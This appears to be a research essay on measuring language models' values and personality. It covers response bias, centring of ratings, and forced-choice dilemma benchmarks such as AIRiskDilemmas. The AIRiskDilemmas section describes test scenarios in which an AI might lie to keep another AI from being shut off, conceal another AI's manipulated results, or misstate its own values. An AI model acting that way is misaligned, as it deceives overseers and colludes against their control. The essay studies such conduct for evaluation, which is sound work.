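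*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applied this check to 56 language models. It used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures a single trait. Five come from the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. The other 24 measure willingness to take risks, some through questions and others through choices between gambles. For comparison, the study used existing answers from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

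They conclude that models' apparent profiles mostly come from response bias, the tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. If the same is true of value surveys, a model that rates security a point lower than people do may simply be giving lower numbers to everything.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as the sum of a trait, a bias and noise:

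*x* = *m* + *k* × (*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *e*

Here *x* is the answer, *m* the midpoint of the scale, *θ* the respondent's level of the trait, *b* the respondent's bias and *e* random noise. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item, on which agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. Over many items the noise averages out, which leaves

forward average *F* = *θ* + *b*

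reverse average *R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

The trait raises one average and lowers the other, while the bias moves both the same way. Half the difference between the averages therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*) / 2

*b* = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − *m*

Suppose a respondent on a five-point scale, where 3 is the midpoint, averages 4.2 on forward-keyed items and 3.8 on reverse-keyed ones. The trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8) / 2 = 3.2, and the bias is (4.2 + 3.8) / 2 − 3 = 1.0. This respondent is close to neutral on the trait but answers both kinds of item one point too high.

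A researcher who had used only the forward-keyed items would have recorded a trait of 4.2. With only the reverse-keyed items, scored backwards as usual, the result would have been 6 − 3.8 = 2.2. In general, if a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the trait score comes out at

*θ* + (1 − 2*p*) × *b*

The bias disappears when half the items are reverse-keyed and has its full effect when none are. Meyer and colleagues therefore warn that a researcher can manufacture a profile by choosing the items.

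The same two averages show what makes respondents differ from one another. The midpoint is a constant, so across respondents

Cov(*F*, *R*) = Cov(*θ* + *b*, *b* − *θ*) = Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*)

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages rise together and the correlation is positive. When trait and bias are independent and the noise is negligible, both averages have the variance Var(*θ*) + Var(*b*), so the correlation *ρ* is the difference between the two variances divided by their sum. Rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

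Var(*b*) / (Var(*θ*) + Var(*b*)) = (1 + *ρ*) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that bias contributes nothing, and a correlation of 0 means that trait and bias contribute equally.

### What the 56 models showed

The correlations had opposite signs in people and models on all five personality traits.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | Without five constant responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 | +.63 |
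| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 | +.57 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 | +.74 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 | +.55 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 | +.59 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. The last column excludes five models that gave the same number for every item, and the result is weaker without them but still holds.

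These percentages describe differences between models. Suppose three models all have an agreeableness of 4 on a five-point scale, with biases of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Their forward averages are 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and their reverse averages are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The correlation between forward and reverse averages is +1 and bias explains 100% of the variation, yet all three models would score as agreeable on a balanced questionnaire. A high bias share is therefore compatible with a real profile that all the models have in common. In this panel, though, the estimated traits were mostly near the midpoint of the scale, so there was little sign of a strong shared personality.

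The panel also consists largely of small models. Meyer and colleagues ran 46 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (median 7.5 billion). The other ten were proprietary models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families, queried in April and May 2026. Among the open models, size correlated only weakly with the amount of bias (−.14 to −.25), and the correlation was not statistically significant for any trait.

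The proprietary models were less biased, with an average absolute bias of 0.23 on the instruments with reverse-keyed items, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average human. The human figure somewhat understates individual bias, because averaging thousands of respondents first lets one person's lean towards agreement cancel another's lean towards disagreement. Compared with a typical individual on the personality questionnaire, the proprietary models had about the same bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. There were too few proprietary models for a separate statistical test. Someone comparing a leading commercial model with the public should expect a moderate bias and not apply the 81–90% to it directly.

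### Why biased answers look reliable

Bias can produce a high Cronbach's alpha, which researchers often report to defend a model's questionnaire scores. Two forward-keyed items both contain *θ* + *b*, so their covariance is Var(*θ*) + Var(*b*). After the researcher reverses the scoring of a reverse-keyed item, that item contains *θ* − *b*, so its covariance with a forward-keyed item is only Var(*θ*) − Var(*b*).

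In a hypothetical group of models, the trait variance is 0.2, the bias variance 0.8 and the noise variance 0.6. Two items keyed the same way correlate at 1.0 / 1.6 = .63, and two keyed in opposite ways at −0.6 / 1.6 = −.38. Ten forward-keyed items then have an alpha of .94, which looks excellent. If the researcher reverses five of them, the average correlation drops to .07 and alpha to .43, although the models have not changed.

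Meyer and colleagues found that, across the 29 instruments, the average correlation between items in the models' answers fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (*r* = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). The models' alphas were .85 to .96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items. Consistency fell to about zero on balanced instruments, and alpha was −.52 on one choice task.

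The answer format also affected the choice tasks, because their options have labels. A model that prefers risk should pick the risky gamble whether it is option A or option B. Many models instead leaned towards one label or position.

The researchers repeated the analysis under ten conditions, varying whether the model saw earlier items, whether they used its written answer or its probabilities, and the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Reversing the options for a whole questionnaire doesn't help, because the scores on all the items still shift together. Trouble with the word "not" didn't seem to be the cause either, since excluding reverse-keyed items with a negation hardly changed the results for personality.

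*MindShift* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire with built-in checks for careless or inconsistent answers, is valid for large language models. When the prompt described a respondent with more or less of a trait, the scores of large versions of Qwen-2 and Llama 3 shifted in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. Models that passed the inconsistency check at the usual human cutoff also had high alphas, while those that failed it gave untrustworthy results.

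The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A model whose answers match a description of an anxious person it was given has understood the items, but this doesn't show what drives its answers without a description, which is the case Meyer and colleagues tested. Screening out inconsistent models before interpreting their scores is still a good idea, and most value questionnaires have no such check.

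### Earlier findings on labels and agreement

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) raised similar doubts about older models in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. On a five-point scale, the bias *b* defined above was 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two. The paper reports 0.6 and 1.5 because its measure of bias is twice *b*. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of about a million human respondents, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

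Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 25 questions from a United States census survey. They presented the answers in many different orders, so that each answer appeared under each letter equally often. A model that responds only to content would then choose "A" in 1/*k* of the cases for a question with *k* options. The researchers measured the departure from this:

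A-bias = P(A) − 1/*k*

All the models had a substantial bias toward the option labeled A, and it was especially strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Averaging over different orders of the options cancels the effect of the letters. After averaging, base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, spread their answers nearly evenly over the options, whatever the question. About half of Americans answer that they are male and half that they are female, while most answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past year. The base models split nearly evenly on both questions. The answers of models with instruction training varied more between questions, but even GPT-4 was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

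An even spread of model answers distorts comparisons between populations. Suppose a model's answers split 50 to 50 on a question where one country splits 55 to 45 and another 90 to 10. The model is 5 percentage points from the first country and 40 from the second, so a researcher may report that the model has learned the first country's outlook. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the models consistently appeared most aligned with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. The pattern also appeared on opinion polls and World Values Survey questions.

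The census questions are a somewhat unfair test. A model has no basis for answering questions about the sex or health insurance of nobody in particular, so an even split is a reasonable response. The opinion questions are better evidence, since a model could have had a consistent leaning on them.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, known as acquiescence. He gave GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Gemma and a Mistral yes/no questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. He first asked each question neutrally, for example whether a clause is valid or void, and then asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that the clause is valid. He reports that the models leaned towards the word "no" in English, whether it meant agreement or disagreement, and showed no clear pattern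 in German or Polish.

Braun's counts for GPT-4o on the 3,394 English questions can be read another way. In the table, "accepted" means that the reply amounted to choosing the first option, such as "valid".

| Wording | First option accepted | First option rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral choice | 2,129 | 1,265 |
| "Do you agree…?" | 1,417 (yes) | 1,977 (no) |
| "Do you disagree…?" | 1,476 (no) | 1,918 (yes) |

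Braun compares both counts of "no" with the 1,265 rejections under the neutral wording and finds an increase each time. But "no" to "Do you disagree?" accepts the first option, so a model consistent with its neutral answers would have said "no" 2,129 times, and GPT-4o did so only 1,476 times. It therefore rejected the first option more often under both wordings than under the neutral one, which looks like a tendency to disagree. The other four models show the same shift in English. This shift could also come from the neutral wording, which always listed the same option first and so would have favoured it in any model that tends to pick the first option.

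On either reading, Braun found no general tendency to agree. Meyer and colleagues found a positive bias in some models and a negative bias in others, so they doubt that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the main cause. Researchers can't correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's ratings, because its direction differs between models.

### Value questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items

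Meyer and colleagues did not test any value questionnaire, and they leave open whether their results extend beyond personality and risk. The design of the PVQ gives reason for concern. Schwartz built each portrait around something that matters to the person described, such as being rich, being successful or having every person treated equally, so "very much like me" always means that the respondent holds the value. The PVQ has no reverse-scored portraits, such as one of a person who does not care about wealth, for which agreement would lower the power score.

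The European Social Survey's revised version keeps to this pattern. According to *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, every item now begins with the words "It is important to this person". The Schwartz Value Survey also follows the pattern, since respondents rate how important each of the desirable goals it lists is. So does the questionnaire that ValueCompass derived from it.

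With no reverse-keyed items, *p* is 0 in the formula for the trait score, and each raw score equals *θ* + *b*. A high alpha on the PVQ is not evidence against bias in a model, since the forward-keyed instruments in the study by Meyer and colleagues had high alphas because of bias.

Comparing a person's PVQ ratings of values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle doesn't show whether that person tends to choose high numbers. A person who puts tradition first will tend to put stimulation low, but only relative to his or her other values. In the six samples that Borg and Bardi analysed, between 76% and 100% of the correlations among raw ratings of the ten values were positive, and the largest single source of differences between people was how highly they rated values overall. Someone who rates both tradition and stimulation highly may therefore care about both or may just like high numbers.

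### What centring removes

Centring offers a way out, at least for priorities. The following derivation applies the response model of Meyer and colleagues to a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items. Write *θ*(*v*) for the importance of value *v* to the respondent. The rating of an item for that value is

*x*(*v*) = *θ*(*v*) + *b* + *e*

Averaging over all the items gives

average *x* = average *θ* + *b* + average *e*

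Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

*x*(*v*) − average *x* = (*θ*(*v*) − average *θ*) + (*e* − average *e*)

The bias *b* is gone, whatever its size or sign, and whether the respondent was a person or a model. The remaining score is the value's importance relative to the respondent's other values, plus some noise.

If a model has the same priorities as a nurse but a bias that lowers its rating of every value by one point, a study that averages the gaps between their raw ratings will report a sizeable misalignment. Centring the ratings, by subtracting each respondent's mean rating from their scores, reduces the gap to zero.

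The objection is therefore strongest against studies that compare raw ratings, such as ValueCompass. On its scale from −2 to 2, a one-point bias moves a model's converted score by 0.25, more than twice the distance of about 0.1 that ValueCompass interprets. A bias towards the lower end would also make a model seem to reject many values, as DeepSeek did in that study.

Rank comparisons after centring are much safer. A bias that is the same for every item shifts all the value scores equally, so it cannot put benevolence at the top and power at the bottom. The rank correlations above 0.8 that Rozen and colleagues found between models and people must come from the content of the items, although most of their prompts described a respondent for the model to imitate. Models could share this order and still differ mainly in bias, as in the example of the three agreeable models.

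Centring also removes the respondent's true average, so centred scores cannot show whether a model gives values in general less importance than people do. In a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the average of the raw answers is *m* + *b*, so it measures only the bias. In the PVQ, the raw average is the true average importance plus the bias, and no calculation can separate the two.

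Even for people, it is unclear what the average rating across values means. Borg and Bardi found that among 54,673 Europeans, those who rated values highly overall also reported feeling more positive about themselves (a correlation of .24), which fits their suggestion that such people are more guided by values. But the question about feeling positive used an agree/disagree scale, so people who agree with everything would also raise this correlation. The correlation with health, which respondents rated from very bad to very good, was .14.

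### When centring fails

The derivation assumes that the bias adds the same amount to every item. If it adds *b*(*j*) to item *j*, centring removes only the average *b* and leaves *b*(*j*) − average *b* in the score. Suppose a model has no real priorities but answers one point too high on half the items. After centring, those items score +0.5 and the rest −0.5, and this profile comes entirely from the bias.

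Uneven bias is likely when a researcher combines questions with different formats. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most stable within one questionnaire and less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks. It was also larger on the risk instruments (0.51 on average) than on the personality ones (0.30). The PVQ suits centring because it uses one scale and similar sentences. The World Values Survey mixes several answer formats, so subtracting one average from every question would not remove the bias. Shuffling the options separately for each PVQ item also makes the bias uneven, so a researcher who does this has to average over many orders before centring.

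A tendency to give answers that look good is harder to correct for, because it depends on what the item says. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and considerate, and a model may rate benevolence highly and power low because such answers sound right. Meyer and colleagues point out that their method would count this tendency as part of the trait. Centring would not remove it either. Schwartz cites studies in Finland and Israel in which people's wish to present themselves well was unrelated to how important they said their values were, but this evidence doesn't necessarily apply to models.

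A pull towards one particular option, like the A-bias, has a different effect. Suppose that a model chooses the rating *c* regardless of the item in a share *w* of its answers and otherwise answers according to its priorities. Its expected rating is

(1 − *w*) × *θ*(*v*) + *w* × *c*

and its centred score is

(1 − *w*) × (*θ*(*v*) − average *θ*)

The values stay in the same order, but the differences between them shrink. If *w* is one half, true priorities of +1, 0 and −1 are measured as +0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the model appears to have much weaker preferences than it does. Standardising would restore the differences if there were no noise, but when the priorities are weak, it also enlarges the noise. The end of the scale causes a similar distortion, because a rating at the maximum can't rise further.

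In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every question, as five of the 56 models did. Its answers then give no information about its priorities, even after centring. The centred scores are all zero, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the model treats all values as equally important.

A researcher can test for some of these problems before relying on centred scores. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items to separate trait from bias, which nobody had yet tried with models for this purpose. On the PVQ, 6 would mean "very much like me" for half the portraits and "not like me at all" for the rest. A model that leans towards high numbers would then overrate the values in the first half and underrate those in the second. Giving each portrait with both versions of the scale would show by how much.

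This would not detect a tendency to choose the words "like me", because choosing them endorses the value whichever number they carry. Detecting that tendency would require new portraits of people to whom a value is unimportant, and the researcher would first have to check with human respondents that rejecting such a portrait means the same as accepting the original.

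## The case for measuring values through choices in concrete situations

Some researchers would rather replace ratings of abstract values than correct them. They argue that items such as "wealth" or "enjoying life" are poorly suited to language models. A model has no money to spend and no leisure time, so its rating has no obvious bearing on what it does for users. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds that training text probably includes the best-known questionnaires, so models may repeat memorised answers.

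The main argument is that a priority shows only when two values conflict. If a respondent rates both truthfulness and care for others at 6, the ratings don't show which would come first when the truth would hurt someone. A choice between the two does, at least for that case. Schwartz similarly justifies centring by arguing that acting on one value usually means sacrificing another.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, distinguish stated preferences, which a model gives when asked about its values, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from its choices. They consider choices the better guide to risk, since a capable model could misrepresent its values when asked. This use of "revealed" is looser than in economics, where it refers to what people actually buy. A model that picks an option in a written dilemma is still only answering a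 question.

### Building a situational item

Recall the nurse who rated her freedom to decide above the hospital's rules, and the model that did the opposite. To test this difference through a choice, a researcher needs a situation in which the system cannot satisfy both values. Suppose the system's list puts patient 12 next, and the nurse asks to see patient 15 first without giving a reason. The system can either

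- keep the list as it is and show the nurse how it worked out the order, or
- move patient 15 to the top and record who made the change.

Both options have to be defensible. If patient 12 were about to die, everyone would choose the first option, and the item would not measure priorities. The options should also avoid words such as "freedom" or "fair", because a model could pick the option with the more admirable word without weighing the situation.

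The researcher has to balance the order of the options. Suppose a model takes whichever option comes first in half of its answers, and in the other half chooses by content, favouring the rules option 80% of the time. If each option comes first equally often, the model chooses the rules option in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% of cases. If the rules option always comes first, the figure is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 100% = 90%. Balancing does not recover the true 80%, but it keeps the measured preference on the correct side of 50%.

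Finally, people should check which value each option expresses, preferably without knowing which one the writer intended, because intentions are a poor guide. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write 80 short pieces of advice, each meant to express one value without naming it. Only nine (11%) appealed noticeably more to people who held the intended value strongly. To express power, for example, GPT-4o advised a lonely person to make contacts in influential circles, which Han and colleagues thought too forced for real people to identify with.

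### How Value Portrait works

Han and colleagues began with about 1.1 million real questions from two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and Dear Abby, an American advice column. They filtered these with simple rules, with GPT-4o-mini and finally by hand, and kept 26 from each source, 104 in all. GPT-4o then wrote five different responses to each question, this time without a target value, for a total of 520 items.

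Han and colleagues recruited 681 people through Prolific, and about 46 of them rated each item. Raters answered the question "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" on the PVQ's six-point labelled scale, then filled in the 21-item PVQ. For each item, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between people's ratings and their scores on each of Schwartz's ten values. They treated a correlation as meaningful if it was stronger than .3 in either direction and statistically significant at the 5% level.

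| Question | Response, shortened | Two strongest correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Should I stay friends with someone who uses drugs? | Ask an adult you both trust to step in | Conformity +.53, self-direction −.36 |
| How else can I deal with boredom that makes me spend? | Look for free adventures, such as exploring the city | Hedonism +.35, security −.34 |
| What can I do if I feel lonely? | Get back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues | Achievement +.49, tradition −.40 |

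Han and colleagues then gave 44 models the same items and the same scale, at a temperature of 0. They averaged over six prompts, three of which listed the answer labels in reverse, and centred each model's scores. Value Portrait uses concrete situations but collects ratings rather than choices.

Most of the models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on tradition, power and achievement. More capable systems have since been released. The pattern largely matches what other teams found with abstract questionnaires, which weakens the claim that such questionnaires provide no information about models. Within a model family, the smaller models mostly had flatter profiles. In the Qwen2.5 family, the variance across the ten values was 0.249 for a model with 14 billion parameters and 0.002 for one with 1.5 billion,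 but 0.113 for the smallest, which has 0.5 billion. A flat profile may only reflect near-constant answers, not balanced priorities.

### What the link to people's values establishes

The correlations show that people who hold a value strongly tend to find certain responses closer to their own thinking. That is firmer evidence than an annotator's opinion about which value a response expresses. Han and colleagues also tested 20 items from each of two earlier datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, on 40 people per item. In these small samples, only one ValueNet item and two FULCRA items correlated with the value on their label.

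A correlation of .3 is modest, since the two rankings share about 9% of their variation. Some of the weakness comes from measurement error in the short PVQ. If its scores have a reliability of .57, the average alpha that Schwartz reports, a perfectly measured value would correlate at about .3 / √.57 = .40.

Chance is a bigger worry. Han and colleagues tested 520 items against ten values, and 549 of the 5,200 tests passed. At the 5% level, up to 260 would pass even if no response had any connection with anyone's values. The items as a group therefore contain real information, but nearly half of the links could be accidental, and readers cannot tell which from the published correlations. Chance would produce only about three correlations as strong as the one between achievement and the advice to contact old friends, so that link is probably real, though it is still hard to explain.

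Han and colleagues checked whether the links between items and values follow Schwartz's circle. When an item correlated with two values in the same direction, the values were on average 1.59 steps apart on the circle, compared with 3.54 steps when the directions differed. They regard this as support for the items, but people's scores on neighbouring values already tend to rise and fall together, so an item that correlates with benevolence by chance will often correlate with universalism too. Only a new sample of raters could separate the real links from the accidental ones.

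A link found in people also does not establish that the items work the same way in models, which is again the problem of measurement invariance. When Han and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to hold each of the ten values in turn, the score for the intended value always rose, but it rose the most in only four cases. The instruction to value benevolence raised the benevolence score by 0.11 and the security score by 1.08. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence, but the result could equally mean that the benevolence items measure something else in GPT-4o.

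They also report alphas of .76 to .96 across models as evidence of reliability. However, they describe scoring only the items that correlate positively with a value, so a "like me" answer always raises the score. If they calculated alpha from uncentred ratings, response bias would have raised it, as it does on any questionnaire without reverse-keyed items.

### MoralChoice and DailyDilemmas

Forced choices avoid part of this problem, because a model cannot endorse both options. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) presented an early example, MoralChoice, and used its 1,367 scenarios to test 28 models that newer systems have since replaced. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reports that the scenarios draw on ten rules of common morality, which fall under doing no harm and not violating trust. In 687 of them, one action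 is plainly right, such as waiting for a pedestrian instead of running her over. The other 680 offer two unattractive actions. For example, a driver who has hit a deer can leave it injured on the road or kill it to end its pain.

Only the ambiguous scenarios can reveal a priority. The clear ones test whether a model understands the task, so mixing the two can mislead. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) still uses MoralChoice, with shuffled options, and measures how similar two AI agents are by how often they choose the same action. Two models that got every clear scenario right and guessed on the rest would agree about 75% of the time, even if they shared no priorities.

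Scherrer and colleagues estimate how probable each choice is, how uncertain the model is and how consistently it chooses. To rank values, a researcher also needs to know which value each action serves. For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write the dilemmas and label the values behind each action. GPT-4 started from an everyday action, such as eating food one dislikes, and added a complication, such as a friend having gone to great trouble to make the dish. It then described what could go wrong after each choice, listed the people affected and named the values at stake, here care for the friend against honesty. Chiu, Jiang and Choi kept 80 dilemmas on each of 17 topics from a set of more than 50,000. These 1,360 dilemmas involve 301 values.

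Their score for a value, or a group of related values, is in effect

score = (times selected − times neglected) / times it occurs

If a value occurs 200 times and a model chooses its side 110 times, the score is +10%. On truthfulness, GPT-4-turbo scored +9.4% and Mixtral-8x7B scored −9.7%. GPT-4-turbo therefore chose the truthful side about 55% of the time and Mixtral-8x7B about 45%, so their behaviour differs less than the opposite signs make it seem.

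Most options also represent several values at once. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses as an example a dilemma in which Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosure represents honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, while silence represents self, independence and privacy. A model that chooses disclosure adds a point to all six values, though only one of them may have influenced the choice. Researchers can separate the influence of each value only if the values appear in different combinations across many dilemmas.

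### AIRiskDilemmas

Chiu, Wang and colleagues moved the method from everyday life to situations an advanced AI system might face. They took 1,040 simple yes/no questions, such as whether the model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each into ten detailed dilemmas. They then drew 3,000 of these dilemmas at random. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

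Chiu, Wang and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify the values behind each action and sort them into 16 classes, such as privacy, care and truthfulness. They derived the classes from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. In the example, reporting honestly counts as a choice for truthfulness, while concealment counts as a choice for protecting patients.

The leading models of early 2025 all ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth and eleventh for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

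The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two named values was more important. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth of 16 values when asked directly, but first when choosing in concrete situations. The two rankings correlated at −.12 for GPT-4o and −.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, so the rankings look unrelated rather than opposed. This is the study's best evidence for measuring choices separately from stated priorities. It doesn't show which ranking is right, since privacy may have ranked first in the choices because the options that protected it were also the lawful or cautious ones.

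Chiu, Wang and colleagues argue that choices are also more consistent than stated preferences. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored .76 for choices and .55 for stated preferences, and GPT-4o scored .69 and .63. However, they compared choices across five settings, such as healthcare and education, and stated preferences across five wordings of the question, so each model's two scores measure different kinds of consistency.

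A further test used HarmBench, which measures how well models resist harmful requests. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher tended to resist better (a correlation of .51), while those that ranked care higher tended to do worse (−.48). Six of the 16 values had significant correlations, compared with about one expected by chance. The rankings therefore seem to be related to behavior outside the dilemmas, but models from the same company often share training methods, so they are not independent cases.

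### From choices to a ranking

A simple count of wins treats a victory over a strong value and one over a weak value alike. Chiu, Wang and colleagues instead use Elo ratings, a method from chess that Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between chatbots, made popular in AI research. In the standard version, if value A has rating *R*(A) and value B has rating *R*(B), the expected probability that A wins is

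*P*(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400))

Suppose truthfulness is at 1,100 and care at 1,000. The exponent is −100 / 400 = −0.25, and 10 to that power is 0.56, so truthfulness should win 1 / 1.56 = 64% of their meetings. After each one, its rating changes by

*K* × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the step. With *K* at 32, a win adds 32 × (1 − 0.64) = 11.5 points to truthfulness, and a loss takes away 32 × 0.64 = 20.5. Care moves by the same amount in the other direction. If truthfulness wins 64 of 100 meetings, its gains and losses cancel and the lead stays at about 100 points.

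A table of ranks doesn't show the size of these leads. A value 5 points ahead of another ranks higher, but it is expected to win only 50.7% of the time.

The ratings also depend on what is at stake in each dilemma. If most of the dilemmas involve telling a small lie to save a patient's life, care will rank above truthfulness for nearly every model. The order will reverse if they involve committing a serious fraud to do someone a minor kindness. An Elo ranking therefore describes a model's priorities within a particular set of dilemmas, though it is still fair to compare models on the same set.

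### Who writes and labels the items

Critics object that one model's tendencies may shape the items used to test other models. GPT-4's dilemmas involve truthfulness far more often than most other virtues, and Chiu, Jiang and Choi themselves see this as a sign of GPT-4's leanings. They also compared each of 30 Reddit posts with the three dilemmas most similar to it, and judged about half of the pairs to be alike. This suggests that many of the dilemmas are realistic, although they were judging their own dataset.

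Another remedy is to start from real problems, as Han and colleagues did. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) also takes its dilemmas from real posts, and uses a model to label each option with the single most important value behind it. This avoids long lists of values, but the labels still come from a model.

The check on the value labels in AIRiskDilemmas was limited. For 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas, two people per dilemma rated how well the listed values supported the action, and the average was 4.25 out of 5. They rated only values that Claude had listed, so the check could not show whether Claude had left out the most important one. In one dilemma, about playing down another AI's risks in a report, protection is listed on both sides, so either choice is weak evidence of how highly a model ranks protection.

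The low hit rates that Han and colleagues found for other datasets are less damaging than they first appear, because the labels measure something different. A label in AIRiskDilemmas names the value an action serves, while a correlation in Value Portrait shows which people a response appeals to. Advice to call old friends, for example, may serve benevolence and still appeal most to ambitious people. To find out which value a model favors when values conflict, a researcher needs the first kind of label, checked by people who have not seen the model's answer.

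### Language and missing human answers

AIRiskDilemmas is only in English. Chiu, Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that differences in language ability would otherwise affect the results, though they accept that their set of values may lean towards Western ideas. Their argument is reasonable for comparing models, but it does not support claims about people in general.

The lack of human answers matters more for comparisons with people. For AIRiskDilemmas, people checked the value labels but did not make the choices, and Chiu, Jiang and Choi checked DailyDilemmas against Reddit without recruiting anyone. If a model ranks privacy first on these dilemmas, we don't know whether people would too. Collecting their choices is straightforward. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) reports that 30 Chinese university students received the same scenarios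 as four models. With only 30 people, though, the standard error is about 9 percentage points when answers to a question split evenly.

Human data from a different instrument are a poor substitute for data from the same one. Han and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores on Value Portrait with PVQ scores from 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. GPT-4o scored 0.58 higher on tradition when told that it was male than when told that it was female, while women in the survey scored 0.11 higher than men. They conclude that GPT-4o has a biased view of the sexes. They may well be right, but the model and the people answered different items, so the difference between instruments could explain some of the gap. Supporters of a shared questionnaire warn against comparing scores in this way.

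### What a forced choice hides

A forced choice doesn't show how strongly a model prefers the option it picks. Greedy decoding, which Chiu, Wang and colleagues used wherever a model allowed it, makes this worse. If a model has a 51% probability of choosing truthfulness over care in each of 100 dilemmas, truthfulness wins all 100, just as it would at 95%. Scherrer and colleagues avoid this by sampling each answer repeatedly.

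Researchers can also mistake the effect of option order for a value preference. The prompt for AIRiskDilemmas always labels taking the proposed action "Action 1" and not taking it "Action 2". A model that tends to choose the first option will therefore appear to favour the values Claude attached to acting, while a model that tends not to intervene will appear to favour the values attached to not acting. Researchers could detect the first tendency by presenting every dilemma in both orders. To detect the second, they would have to rewrite the questions so that each value is sometimes attached to acting and sometimes to not acting.

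Researchers could also add "no clear preference" as a third option. A cautious model might choose it in every hard case, leaving few choices for ranking values, so it is safer to present each dilemma both with and without the third option.

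## Whether repeated model answers can stand beside a human population

Researchers who collect ratings or choices from a model many times must decide what the repeated answers represent, because whether the model resembles a human population depends on it. Suppose a researcher asks a model one question with a five-point scale 100 times, and it answers 3 every time. Of 100 people asked the same question, 50 answer 1 and 50 answer 5. Both averages are 3, but none of the people answered 3.

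### What a run represents

If the researcher treats the model as a single respondent, the runs are repeated measurements of it, like the Israeli students' two PVQ sittings. The model's answers are then moderate and very consistent, and the fair comparison is with individual people, each of whom is two points away from it.

A researcher may instead treat each run as a different respondent, as Libovický (2026) does in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, following other researchers who argue that a language model is more like a collection of agents than a single agent. The fair comparison is then between two samples, including how widely the answers in each are spread. The model in the example would count as 100 people who all give the same moderate answer, which is very different from a population split in half.

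The model's answer can also be an estimate of what people say on average. In that case, 3 is exactly right. Any spread between runs is uncertainty about the estimate, so comparing that spread with the spread of people's answers makes no sense.

The same 100 answers therefore match each person poorly and the population poorly, but match the population's average exactly. Researchers have to state which of these three comparisons they are making before they choose a formula.

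### Whose values the question is about

The wording of the question matters as much as how the researcher interprets the repeated runs. A researcher could ask how important rules are to the respondent, how important they should be to a hospital's AI system, or how important nurses in Poland would say rules are, and would need different human data for each question.

| Question | Human answers to compare with | What close agreement shows |
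|---|---|---|
| What does the respondent value? | People's ratings of their own values | The model describes itself as people describe themselves |
| What should an AI system value? | People's opinions about AI systems | The model shares the public's view of such systems |
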